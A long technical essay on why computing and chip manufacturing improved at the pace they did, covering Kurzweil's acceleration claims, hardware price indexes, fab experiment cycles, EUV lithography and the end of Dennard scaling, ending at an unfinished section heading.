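The growth was not steady. Progress slowed in the years when design automation was getting started, and then became more than twice as fast. A statistical test on the individual machines dates the second speed-up to around 1985 and limits the slowdown to the 1970s. Some of the variation comes from the mix of machines. The median machine of the 1980s was only about twice as powerful as that of the 1970s, but it did each calculation at less than a tenth of the cost, which suggests that small, cheap computers had entered the sample. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus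 2001), an earlier version of the study, gives an average growth rate for computer power of 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001, which does not show these changes.

### Kurzweil's shrinking doubling time

Ray Kurzweil looked at similar data and saw acceleration throughout. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century machines on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the line curved upwards. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) reports that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He called this double exponential growth, since the growth rate itself grows exponentially. On this view, growth was accelerating all along, and people missed it because they looked only at transistors.

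Kurzweil explained it with two feedback loops. His equations are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

dW/dt = c·V

The result is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. To make it accelerate, he adds N, the resources that society spends on computing, which grow exponentially as computers become more useful:

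dW/dt = c·N·V

The growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it also rises exponentially. So in Kurzweil's model, better computers alone produce steady growth, and the acceleration comes from ever larger spending. He also assumes that each improvement is no harder to find than the last in proportion to what is already known, which amounts to setting the exponents α and β equal.

Kurzweil extended his fitted curve into the future, so it can be checked against later hardware. The curve's doubling time falls from a little over 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023, by which time $1,000 should have bought 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at the usual 32-bit precision. That is about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, some 200 times less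 than the curve predicted. Counting less precise calculations would narrow the gap without closing it, and the gap is wider in practice because most programs cannot reach peak speed. Measured from the curve's value for 2000, computing per dollar doubled about every 19 months on average, rather than at the accelerating pace the curve predicted.

The claim also fits the twentieth century less well than his three dates suggest. In Nordhaus's figures, the halving time lengthened between the 1960s and the 1980s, which could not happen if growth only sped up. Zhang cites work by Jonathan Koomey, who found that the computing done per unit of energy doubled about every 1.57 years over several decades, and that this interval did not tend to shorten. Koomey later revised the interval to 2.6 years.

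Kurzweil's view that growth accelerated has some statistical support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examined six long records of data storage, transmission and computing speed, five of them starting in the nineteenth century. All six were statistically inconsistent with a single exponential but consistent with a shrinking doubling time. However, a quantity that improved by 3 per cent a year until 1944 and by a constant 40 per cent a year afterwards would also fail the test for a single exponential and appear to accelerate. Over a century and a half, the test detects the change from adding machines to computers, but it can't show whether one generation of chips sped up the next.

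### What the price indexes show

Economists have also measured the pace through prices, and their results depend heavily on method. A matched-model index follows the price of the same product over time. If a manufacturer keeps the old model's price unchanged and sells a better one for the same money, this index shows no fall. To build a hedonic index, economists use data on many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as clock speed, and then calculate how much the price of the same bundle of features has fallen.

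Studies available around 1990 estimated that quality-adjusted computer prices fell 20 to 30 per cent a year, halving every two to three years, and Tuomi used them to reject the 18-month claim. Later estimates he cites for desktop computers are much closer to Kurzweil's account, with prices falling 18 per cent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 per cent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 per cent from 1994 to 1999. But another economist, Ariel Pakes, used a different method and got about 17 per cent a year for the late 1990s. Memory chip prices, by contrast, fell more slowly over time, from 41 per cent a year in the late 1970s to 19 per cent a year from 1986 to 1996.

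The argument over the years after 2000 is sharper, because it concerns whether Moore's law was still bringing benefits. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* quotes the official US price index for the chips in personal computers, which fell 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29 per cent a year after that. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel disputed the slowdown, arguing that processor prices had kept falling rapidly. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, they admitted that this left the puzzle of why computers were not getting cheaper as quickly.

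Flamm argues that progress in processors was not steady. He reviewed the evidence that Intel's quality-adjusted prices had kept falling at the old rate and concluded that the statistical model behind it had probably left out features that affect a chip's price. His own hedonic index, built from list prices and retail sales, shows the price decline slowing markedly. The speed of single processors was also growing more slowly, which fits his account better than a steady decline in prices. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used a wider measure that included new types of chip and rented cloud computing. They found a later slowdown, with the cost of computation falling quickly until the mid-2010s and more slowly since. Both results can be right, since buyers who could move their work from Intel processors to other chips escaped some of the slowdown.

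### Which periods were steady

| Period | Transistors | Manufacturing process | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–75 | Doubled about every year on the most complex chips | No regular node cycle yet | Halved about every 20 months |
| 1975 to mid-1990s | Doubled about every two years on processors, and every 18 months on memory chips | New node every three years | Slow in the 1970s, much faster after 1985 |
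| Mid-1990s to 2014 | Doubled about every two years on processors | New node every two years | Halved about every year at first, then disputed |
| After 2014 | Density took over three years to double | Nearly five years between Intel's nodes | Fell more slowly |

Tuomi was right that no single rate covers all this. Steady growth describes transistor counts on leading processors well from 1971 to about 2012, and the node cycle fairly well within each of its two long stretches. Growth in computing per dollar accelerated from the mid-1980s until about 2000.

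The pace of manufacturing responded very little to better computers, and this still needs explaining. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, Nordhaus's median cost of computing fell about four-million-fold, while the interval between nodes fell from three years to two, so new processes arrived 1.5 times as often. If better computers caused all of that speedup, and the road map and Intel's catching up caused none of it, then making computers 1 per cent better raised the pace by less than 0.03 per cent, after allowing for whatever became harder along the way. The industry was also hiring more engineers throughout, so the true figure is probably lower.

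## The view that fabrication experiments set the pace

The simplest explanation for that weak response is that engineers had to try each new process on real wafers, and a faster computer does not speed up the etching or heating. A former Intel employee who answered Yudkowsky in the comments to *Sustained Strong Recursion*, under the name Jed, estimated that computers from ten years ahead would make each design cycle run hundreds of times faster. But he said that process development needs many physical experiments, and "much of that wouldn't go faster". Because the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, he expected faster design to give Intel more radical designs rather than bigger chips. Jed had run an AI laboratory in Intel's process area but had never designed a process. He suspected that better computers would have helped process development too, and called his assumption of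 no effect very conservative.

### How engineers develop a process node

Engineers group the steps of a process into modules, such as lithography, etching and metal wiring. A new node combines modules from the previous node with new ones, some of which need new machines. According to *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996), engineers first adjust each new step until it gives the same result every time. They then join the steps into a complete flow, where new problems appear because one step disturbs another. They test the finished chips for performance and endurance, and finally the fab raises output to commercial volume. One fab manager told Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery to expect at least one major problem from every new module.

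Much of this knowledge was craft. In a talk reported in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), the Berkeley economist Mowery said that process development relied remarkably little on simulation or dependable predictive models. His example was Intel's "copy exactly" policy. When Intel moved a process to another plant, it duplicated everything, down to the length of the pipes, because its engineers did not understand the process well enough to know which details they could change.

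A full test takes as long as a wafer takes to go through the fab. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7 nm chips went into production, says an advanced logic process has 600 to 1,000 steps or more and usually takes a day to a day and a half per mask layer. The last column of the table is two years divided by the time for one pass through the fab.

| Node | Mask layers | Days for a wafer to pass through | Passes in two years, one after another |
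|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 40 | 18 |
| 14/10 nm | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| 7 nm (forecast) | 80–85 | 80–85 | 9 |
| 5 nm (forecast, without new lithography) | 100 | 100 | 7 |

Engineers can answer some questions without a full pass by testing one module on a "short loop", a wafer that goes through only the relevant steps. Finding faults caused by interactions between distant steps still requires the whole flow. Chip History's *Faster learning cycles* divides each cycle into the time to form a question, the time to get an answer and the time to decide what to do next. Faster computers can shorten the first and last, but in a fab most of the waiting is for the answer.

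The fab also has to bring down the defect density, the number of faults per square centimetre of wafer. If faults land at random, the share of working chips is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D the defect density. For a one-square-centimetre chip, a density of 2 leaves 14 per cent working and a density of 0.2 leaves 82 per cent, so each good chip costs a sixth as much at the lower density. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making the same kind of memory chip. A chip cost about $15 before yield losses, and poor early yields added almost $14 to one producer's cost. Fabs that started with a high defect density also found it very hard to catch up. A new node therefore pays only after many rounds of finding a fault, changing a step and running more wafers.

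### A constant shrink at a constant interval

Each node shrinks lengths to about 0.7 of their previous size, which doubles density. If a new node arrives every T years, density after t years is

n(t) = n₀ × 2^(t/T)

This is steady exponential growth, and its formula does not include the speed of the designers' computers. T is the number of learning cycles a node needs multiplied by the length of a cycle, so the doubling time stays constant as long as neither changes.

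Giving computers a share of the work makes little difference to the pace. If wafer runs take up 18 of the 24 months between nodes and calculation takes the other six, infinitely fast computers would cut the interval to 18 months, and no later improvement in computers could cut it further. This follows from Amdahl's law, the principle in computer engineering that the part of a task that does not speed up limits the speedup of the whole.

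In the earlier model, this amounts to a feedback exponent α close to zero for manufacturing. Steady growth with a constant workforce then needs a difficulty exponent β near zero as well. The argument gives a good reason for a small α but none for a small β, and there are signs that β was not small. Starting from 1,000 nm, the first shrink removes 300 nm and the sixth only 50, yet steady growth requires both to take the same time. The number of steps and mask layers kept rising, and a wafer took 50% longer to get through the fab at 14 nm than at 28 nm. If every node had needed the same number of passes in sequence, the interval between nodes would have grown in proportion well before 2014. Companies must have made up for the longer passes, for example by adding engineers or running more wafers at once. So the fab argument is better at explaining why growth did not accelerate than why it stayed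 steady.

### Thirty-three years of extreme ultraviolet lithography

Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Lithography machines used 436 nm light in the mid-1980s and later used 193 nm light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT focused the first EUV images and reported them in 1986 to an audience that was "highly skeptical", according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by the optics society SPIE. Andrew Hawryluk of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had an equally bad reception two years later, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history written for ASML, the Dutch company that now makes all EUV machines. A call from Bell Labs a week afterwards led to government money. Chip makers, including Intel, then paid for a joint programme at the American national laboratories, which cost $300 million according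 to Sandia's *Decades of innovation*.

ASML started its own EUV programme in 1997, began working with the Americans in 1999 and shipped two prototypes to research centres in 2006. Samsung received a pre-production machine in 2010. The first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had set up ASML's programme, once predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted that he was off by 13 years.

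Almost everything absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a high vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Many materials give off gas in a vacuum, so ASML had to find out which ones it could use and how to clean them. Engineers had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but the German optics firm Zeiss dealt with them comparatively early.

The light source took much longer. It fires a laser twice at each of 50,000 droplets of tin a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The first prototype reached a hundredth of the intended power. Wolff Zatezalo (2021) describes in *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* how the team could not get past 80 watts and spent about a year going back to basics. New measurements showed how to reach 160 watts, and a different arrangement of the laser pulses took the source past 200 in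 a laboratory test. The final adjustments to reach 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, took about six more months, which the team found the most frustrating.

Computation could have helped most with the light source. LLNL's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* (2016) reported that Livermore's plasma codes could reproduce ASML's measurements, and an ASML scientist expected the work to shorten the time to market for future high-power sources. Faster computers and better codes ten years earlier might have saved ASML some of the year it spent at 80 watts. But the codes had to be checked against experimental data, and by 2016 ASML had been shipping machines for a decade. Simulation could have helped much less with the vacuum materials or mirror polishing, and not at all with the sceptical audiences. Eleven of the 33 years had passed before ASML began. After the machines arrived, chip makers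 still needed one or two nodes to adapt their masks, light-sensitive films and design software to them.

Meanwhile, the industry kept shrinking transistors with 193 nm light. By the usual optical limit, this light should not print features smaller than about 69 nm, but Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that better illumination and computational lithography had stretched it to the 14 nm node. Fabs also split dense layers between two or more masks, which made each wafer take longer to process. An ASML director told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could cut that time by at least a month at 7 nm, though ASML sells EUV machines and so had an interest in the claim. EUV therefore fits poorly with the view that fabrication experiments set the pace. One of the industry's most important experimental programmes ran 13 years late, yet new nodes still arrived every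 two years for the first eight of those years because engineers found a workaround.

### What computers did speed up

Computers helped with process work, mostly before and after the wafer run. Device simulators calculate how a transistor of a given shape and material will behave, so engineers can reject many versions without making them. Mowery said computers had enormously improved process control and the collection and analysis of data in the fab. Advanced process control, a common technique, uses measurements to correct a machine's settings during production. The industry association SEMI describes it as established practice on millions of wafers. Jed described a colleague at Intel who worked out how to watch a running chip through a scanning electron microscope, wrote much of the control software himself, and found the source of serious process faults that nobody had been able to diagnose.

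Engineers learned more from each wafer with these tools, but they still needed wafers. Mowery compared chip making with the chemical industry of the 1940s and 1950s, which tried out each new process in a small pilot plant before building a full-sized one. Computer simulation later reduced the need for pilot plants. He thought that chip makers' incomplete understanding of their own processes would hold back a similar shift to simulation, and faster computers do not fill the gaps in that understanding.

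### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) tested the limit directly in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. They worked at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, and built a simulation of one process step, etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma. A player submitted recipes, each a combination of settings such as pressure, power and gas flow, and got back measurements and a picture of the hole. The simulation charged $1,000 per recipe and another $1,000 per batch, based on real costs. A random recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting the target.

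Three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three people with no relevant experience played. The engineers usually changed one or two settings at a time and submitted about four recipes per batch. They improved quickly at first and then struggled to get every measurement right at once. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, and the juniors spent about twice as much as the seniors for the same progress.

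The computer players were three kinds of Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Each began with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching, and played 100 times. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. One attempt was allowed to continue past the engineer's total cost, and it succeeded at $739,000.

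The algorithms did much better when the engineer chose the first recipes, then handed over the data and a narrower range of settings to search. The handover came at one of five points. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little information, and handing over too late meant paying to test the engineer's recipes when the algorithm would have chosen better ones. At the best point, the median cost with the strongest algorithm was $52,000.

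The algorithms lacked data because each trial cost a thousand dollars or more, and faster computers would hardly have helped. An accurate enough simulator would have, but a later talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, described the one in the game as "not precisely predictive". The game also measured money, not time. The algorithms submitted one recipe per batch, so halving the cost would not necessarily have halved the wait.

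Later work has given algorithms more of the engineers' knowledge. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) generates plasma-etch recipes automatically, but within ranges set by senior and junior engineers. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for an equipment maker, applied the Lam team's type of algorithm to cutting wafers into chips. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model the process manuals and access to the layout, and lets it write new rules for correcting masks, whereas Kanarik's algorithms could only adjust a fixed list of settings. But this agent gets its feedback from commercial software, with ten evaluations per case, so it doesn't have to wait for wafers to be processed.

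Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, propose extending this to the whole of development, with models doing the exploring and wafers kept for checking the results. They do not measure how much this would shorten the development of a node. Their history also weakens the fab view, because they write that physical trials were cheap and easy to get during the decades of steady shrinking and became the main constraint only at advanced nodes. If so, the fab explains the recent slowdown better than the earlier steady pace. But Appleyard and colleagues' evidence from the 1990s suggests that trials were already scarce, at least in some companies.

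### Running more experiments at once

Wafers take weeks, but a company with enough money can run many at the same time. On Kanarik's figures, blind guessing over the whole range of settings would take about 33,000 recipes on average, or $33 million for one step. Within the range that the expert had narrowed down, each recipe had a 0.27 per cent chance of success, so a single batch of about 1,100 would have a 95 per cent chance of including one that worked. That batch would cost $1.1 million, about ten times the expert's bill, but it would replace some twenty rounds with one. Spending more can therefore save much time on a single step, once somebody knows roughly where to look. It saves less when hundreds of steps interact and the faults appear only at the end of the flow.

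Evidence from real fabs supports the same view. In a 1996 study, Appleyard and colleagues report that companies reduced defects faster when they put more engineers on the problem, though this took attention away from other processes in the same fab. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a later paper, also attributes the learning curve to deliberate effort and not to production volume alone. The 1996 study also followed two companies under invented names. Supreme Technologies attempted a memory process in which about 90 per cent of the steps were new, compared with a typical 50 to 55 per cent. Its development fab had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to wait, and the project finished about a year late. Multiplex Electronics kept at least 70 per cent of its steps from one generation to the next. It developed each process in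 the fab that later became its first factory for the product, and by the time of handover that fab made up to seven times as many wafers a week as Supreme's development fab.

Much of a wafer's time in a fab is also a matter of choice. The largest part is spent waiting for machines, and a fab running well below capacity could move wafers through in close to the bare processing time, but expensive equipment would sit idle. Rapidus, a new Japanese chip maker, plans to process wafers singly instead of in batches. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises 50 days instead of the usual 120, and 15 for urgent orders. Rapidus has yet to show this in mass production, which it plans for 2027. The idea dates from 2000 or earlier, since *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024) takes the estimated savings from a conference paper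 of that year.

Companies can also start on one node before they finish the last. If a node takes six years to develop and three teams start two years apart, a new node still arrives every two years. A long development time then delays each node but doesn't slow the rate at which nodes appear. The overlap has limits, because each node reuses much of the one before. Multiplex's managers told Appleyard and colleagues that predicting the requirements more than one generation ahead was too difficult. Physical trials therefore set a minimum interval between nodes, but money and management determined how much longer the actual interval was.

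Mowery himself told the workshop that design had held the industry back more than manufacturing, and he saw the lengthening of Moore's doubling time from one year to eighteen months as a sign of this. The slowdown after 1975 only partly supports him, since Mollick traces its early arrival to a physical weakness in a new type of memory.

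## How the end of Dennard scaling flattened single-chip performance

For about thirty years, each new process node gave designers more and faster transistors that, in principle, ran no hotter. An engineer who bought a workstation built on the latest node could run the same software faster. That gain ended in the mid-2000s, and its loss is an obvious candidate for what held back the feedback loop between computers and chip design.

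### The scaling rule of 1974

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor and keep it working. In a MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a channel in the silicon. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin insulating layer and controls the current. If engineers shorten the channel and change nothing else, the drain's voltage starts to affect the whole channel and the gate loses control.

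Dennard and his co-authors divided every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor κ. They also multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same throughout the smaller device, and the electrons move as fast as before.

The gate and the channel form a capacitor, which has to charge up before the transistor switches. Its capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by t, the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by a factor of κ² and t by a factor of κ, so C falls by a factor of κ. The current I is proportional to (W/L) × (1/t) × V², where W and L are the width and length of the channel and V is the voltage. W/L doesn't change, 1/t rises by a factor of κ and V² falls by a factor of κ², so I also falls by a factor of κ.

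The delay of a transistor is the time that the current needs to move the charge:

delay = C × V / I = (1/κ) × (1/κ) / (1/κ) = 1/κ

The clock can therefore run κ times faster. Each switch uses energy proportional to C × V², which falls by a factor of κ³. Since the transistor switches κ times as often, its power falls by a factor of κ². But κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per unit area stays the same. The IBM team concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

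Dennard and his colleagues tested the scaling rule with κ = 5, equivalent to nearly five modern nodes, by making transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five for the smaller device, the two sets of current-voltage curves nearly coincided. Electrons moved about 10 per cent less easily in the smaller device because of its extra impurities.

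A typical node has κ = 1.4, so a chip of the same size and power gets twice the transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, or about 2.7 times the raw computing. With a new node every two years, that is steady growth of 66 per cent a year. The fab argument didn't explain why progress didn't get harder. This rule partly does, because each shrink brought the same proportional gain as the last, however much money or effort it took.

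### How closely the industry followed it

In his slides, Horowitz remarks of the full rule, "Actually we never really did that." *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, some of them from Intel and IBM, explains that chip makers held the supply voltage at 5 volts during the late 1970s and 1980s so that new chips would work with old ones. The circuits of the time, called nMOS, drew current continuously, and the power of the largest chips rose from about one watt to more than ten. The industry then changed to CMOS circuits, which draw significant power only while switching. This cut a processor's power roughly tenfold, enough for the industry to keep 5 volts through four generations, down to features of half a micrometre. After that, the voltage did fall in step with the feature size, until the 130 nm node.

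Even so, the power per unit of area rose about 30-fold over the period, mainly because designers doubled the clock speed with each generation instead of raising it 1.4 times. They got the extra speed by cutting the processor's work into shorter steps. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the length of a clock cycle fell from 60–90 times the delay of one simple gate at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 times in 2003–04. The steps could not have become much shorter, since each has to contain some logic.

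The speed also required disproportionately more transistors and power. Intel's engineers had a rule of thumb, Pollack's rule, that doubling the transistors in a processor made it only about 50 per cent faster. Built with the same manufacturing technology, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as a 486 but would use 23 times the power. By the early 2000s, processors were approaching 130 watts, which the National Research Council considered the limit for air cooling.

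### Leakage and the voltage floor

The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. Below it, the current doesn't drop to zero. Heat gives the electrons in the channel a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that should stop them. The fraction that gets across falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so the current through a transistor that is switched off is

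I_off = I₀ × 10^(−V_t/S)

Here V_t is the threshold voltage, I₀ is roughly constant, and S is the change in voltage that changes the current tenfold. S cannot be smaller than (kT/q) × ln 10, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so S is at least 60 millivolts. S is larger in real transistors because the gate controls the barrier imperfectly and a working chip is hot. The National Research Council uses 100 millivolts for S.

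That minimum doesn't depend on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it. Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts. The table shows what happens if the threshold falls by a factor of 1.4 at each node, as Dennard's rule requires, with S at 100 millivolts.

| Node | Threshold voltage | Leakage compared with the previous node | Leakage compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
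| Start | 800 mV | – | 1 |
| First shrink | 571 mV | 190 times | 190 |
| Second | 408 mV | 43 times | 8,300 |
| Third | 292 mV | 15 times | 120,000 |
| Fourth | 208 mV | 7 times | 830,000 |

For years these increases in leakage mattered little, because leakage had started from almost nothing. By the 90 nm node, it was a significant part of total power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, explain that the threshold voltage had reached its best value for a supply voltage of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance. Lowering only the supply voltage would have slowed the transistors, whose speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold.

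Designers could still choose how to balance leakage against switching power. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that a chip uses the least power at a given speed when leakage is about 30 per cent of switching power, so they regard the high leakage of fast chips as deliberate. Designers now chose the supply voltage to strike this balance, and shrinking the transistor no longer lowered that voltage much. *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas, 2012) reports that transistor counts had grown tenfold over a decade while the supply voltage fell by only 30 per cent.

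Ways around the limit are expensive or help only once. Cooling a chip with liquid nitrogen to 77 degrees above absolute zero would cut the minimum S to about 15 millivolts, but for an ordinary computer the refrigeration would cost more than it saved. A thinner insulator gives the gate better control, but by the mid-2000s the insulator was only a few atoms thick and electrons were tunnelling through it. New insulating materials and fin-shaped channels later brought S closer to 60 millivolts, the minimum at room temperature for any transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier.

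Engineers had thirty years' notice of these problems. Dennard and his colleagues wrote in 1974 that subthreshold current does not scale. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, part of an online forum discussion, points to a 1995 paper in which Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained the problem at length and expected it to stay manageable until 2004. Engineers' computers improved greatly over that time and let them model leakage more accurately, but better computers couldn't change the thermal energy of an electron.

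### One shrink at a fixed voltage

Suppose a node divides lengths by 1.4 but keeps the voltage constant. The energy of a switch is still proportional to C × V², but now only the capacitance C falls.

| After one shrink, κ = 1.4 | Dennard's rule | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 1.96 | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Supply voltage | × 0.71 | × 1 | × 1 |
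| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.51 | × 1 | × 0.71 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 1.96 | × 1.4 |

At full speed, power per unit of area doubles with every node. After five nodes, a chip the same size as a 100-watt processor would draw about 2,900 watts. Even at a constant clock speed, it would draw 540 watts.

If a chip has to stay at 100 watts, the energy of each operation limits how many it can do per second. That energy falls by a factor of 1.4 per node, so computing per chip rises by the same factor, compared with 2.7 under Dennard's rule. With a new node every two years, growth drops from 66 per cent a year to 18. In the earlier model, this means the same research effort suddenly produced a much smaller improvement.

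### Clock speeds and multiple cores

Intel's fastest processor ran at 100 MHz in early 1994 and at 3.8 GHz by the end of 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 GHz in short bursts. Markov notes that the industry's road map had forecast 10 GHz for the 45 nm node, but processors at that node ran at 3 to 4 GHz. So the forecasters had either underestimated the known limits or counted on someone finding a way around them.

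In 2004, Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor that, according to Markov, would have needed awkward cooling. A marketing director at the processor company Codasip told Semiconductor Engineering that a Pentium 5 planned to run at 5 or 7 GHz was also dropped because of heat. Manufacturers then began to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

Figures from the National Research Council show why replacing one large core with two smaller ones helped. By Pollack's rule, a core with half the transistors has about two-thirds of the speed. Power consumption in Intel's designs had risen in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73, so a core with two-thirds of the speed needs about half the power. Two such cores use as much power and silicon as the original and do a third more work, if the work can be split between them.

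Adding cores often speeds up a program by much less than the number of cores. If 10 per cent of a program has to run in sequence, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from 64 cores to less than nine times. With 1 per cent in sequence, the limit is about 39 times. Hennessy (2020) notes in his slides that a chip's energy use grows with the number of active cores, so performance would have to grow with it too, which Amdahl's law makes very unlikely. Chip designers had the same problem, because much of their simulation software ran on one processor at a time.

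In 2006 Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that a modest cut in voltage would allow four times as many processors on a chip at 32 nm as at 65 nm, each 32 per cent faster, for the same total power. The projection assumed that engineers could remove most of the variation between transistors, which forces manufacturers to set the voltage high enough for the worst ones. But Intel's mainstream desktop chips only doubled their core count, from two at 65 nm to four at 32 nm.

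### Dark silicon

If a chip has more transistors than it can power at once, some must stay switched off, and engineers call this part of the chip dark silicon. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, two generations of smaller transistors fit four times as many cores on a chip, but running them all would take twice the power, so half must stay off. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) gives the same figure.

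Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, made the best-known forecast of how much the end of Dennard scaling would limit multicore chips. They collected performance and power data for 152 processors and used the best 45 nm designs to work out the least power and area a core needs at each level of speed. They then projected these limits through five more nodes, to 8 nm. For each node, they searched for the number, size and arrangement of cores that ran a standard set of parallel programs fastest within a fixed area and power budget. Under the industry road map's assumptions, 21 per cent of the chip would have to be powered off at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. The programs would run 7.9 times faster by 2024, compared with 32 times faster if performance had doubled at every node.

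The road map assumed that clock speed would rise 31 per cent per node. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) also modelled a second scenario, based on predictions by Shekhar Borkar of Intel, in which clock speed rose 6 per cent per node and the gain fell to 3.7 times. The simple calculation above gives a gain between those of the two scenarios, since five nodes at 1.4 times each multiply computing by 5.4. The paper's model therefore adds detail, but most of its pessimism follows directly from voltage no longer falling.

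In an interview with Muehlhauser, Esmaeilzadeh translated the two gains into 23 and 14 per cent a year over ten years and called the lower one realistic. He thought companies might stop shrinking transistors for economic reasons before they reached a physical limit, since few customers would pay for transistors they couldn't turn on.

The 2011 forecast's road-map scenario would have taken a 3.2 GHz processor at 45 nm to about 12 GHz at 8 nm, which was far too optimistic. Its cautious scenario gives 4.3 GHz, and the fastest desktop chips did somewhat better. The forecast also had half the chip switched off, which is harder to find in real processors. Soon after the forecast appeared, Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar argued in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011) that it would be better to run every core at a lower clock speed than to switch some off. Server makers largely do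 this. AMD's largest standard-core Epyc processor of 2024 has 128 cores with a base speed of 2.7 GHz and can run all of them at once. It also draws 500 watts, nearly four times as much as the fastest processor in the 2011 data, so AMD avoided part of what was forecast by exceeding the fixed power budget that the forecast assumed.

Other chips do have large dark areas, which their designers use for specialised circuits. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) discusses such circuits as one response to dark silicon, alongside smaller chips and slower clocks. A phone chip has separate blocks for video, the camera and graphics, and most of them are idle at any moment. Each block needs far less energy for its own task than a general processor does, so it can be worth including even if it is usually off. In 2014 Markov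 passed on a warning that 99 per cent of a chip would soon be dark, but nothing on that scale has happened in general-purpose processors.

The 2017 paper on AI supercomputing also argued that Esmaeilzadeh's team had confused two limits, the physical limit on power and Amdahl's law, and so had declared the end of parallel computing too early. Both limits applied to the programs the team tested, so combining them was reasonable. But the objection was right about neural networks, whose arithmetic divides almost perfectly among thousands of small units. Chips that run neural networks still face the power limit, though their makers have raised it. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 draws up to 700 watts, and its Blackwell Ultra of 2025 draws up to 1,400 watts from two large dies in one package. Both far exceed the 130 watts that the National Research Council thought possible with air cooling, yet many H100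 servers are air-cooled.

Heat per unit of area has hardly changed, however. The H100 gives off about 0.9 watts per square millimetre of silicon, and the last single-core Pentium 4s of 2004 gave off about one. Nvidia raised the chip's power budget by using much more silicon and bigger cooling systems. That adds computing but also cost, whereas under Dennard's rule the gain had come without extra silicon or power.

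### Single-processor performance by period

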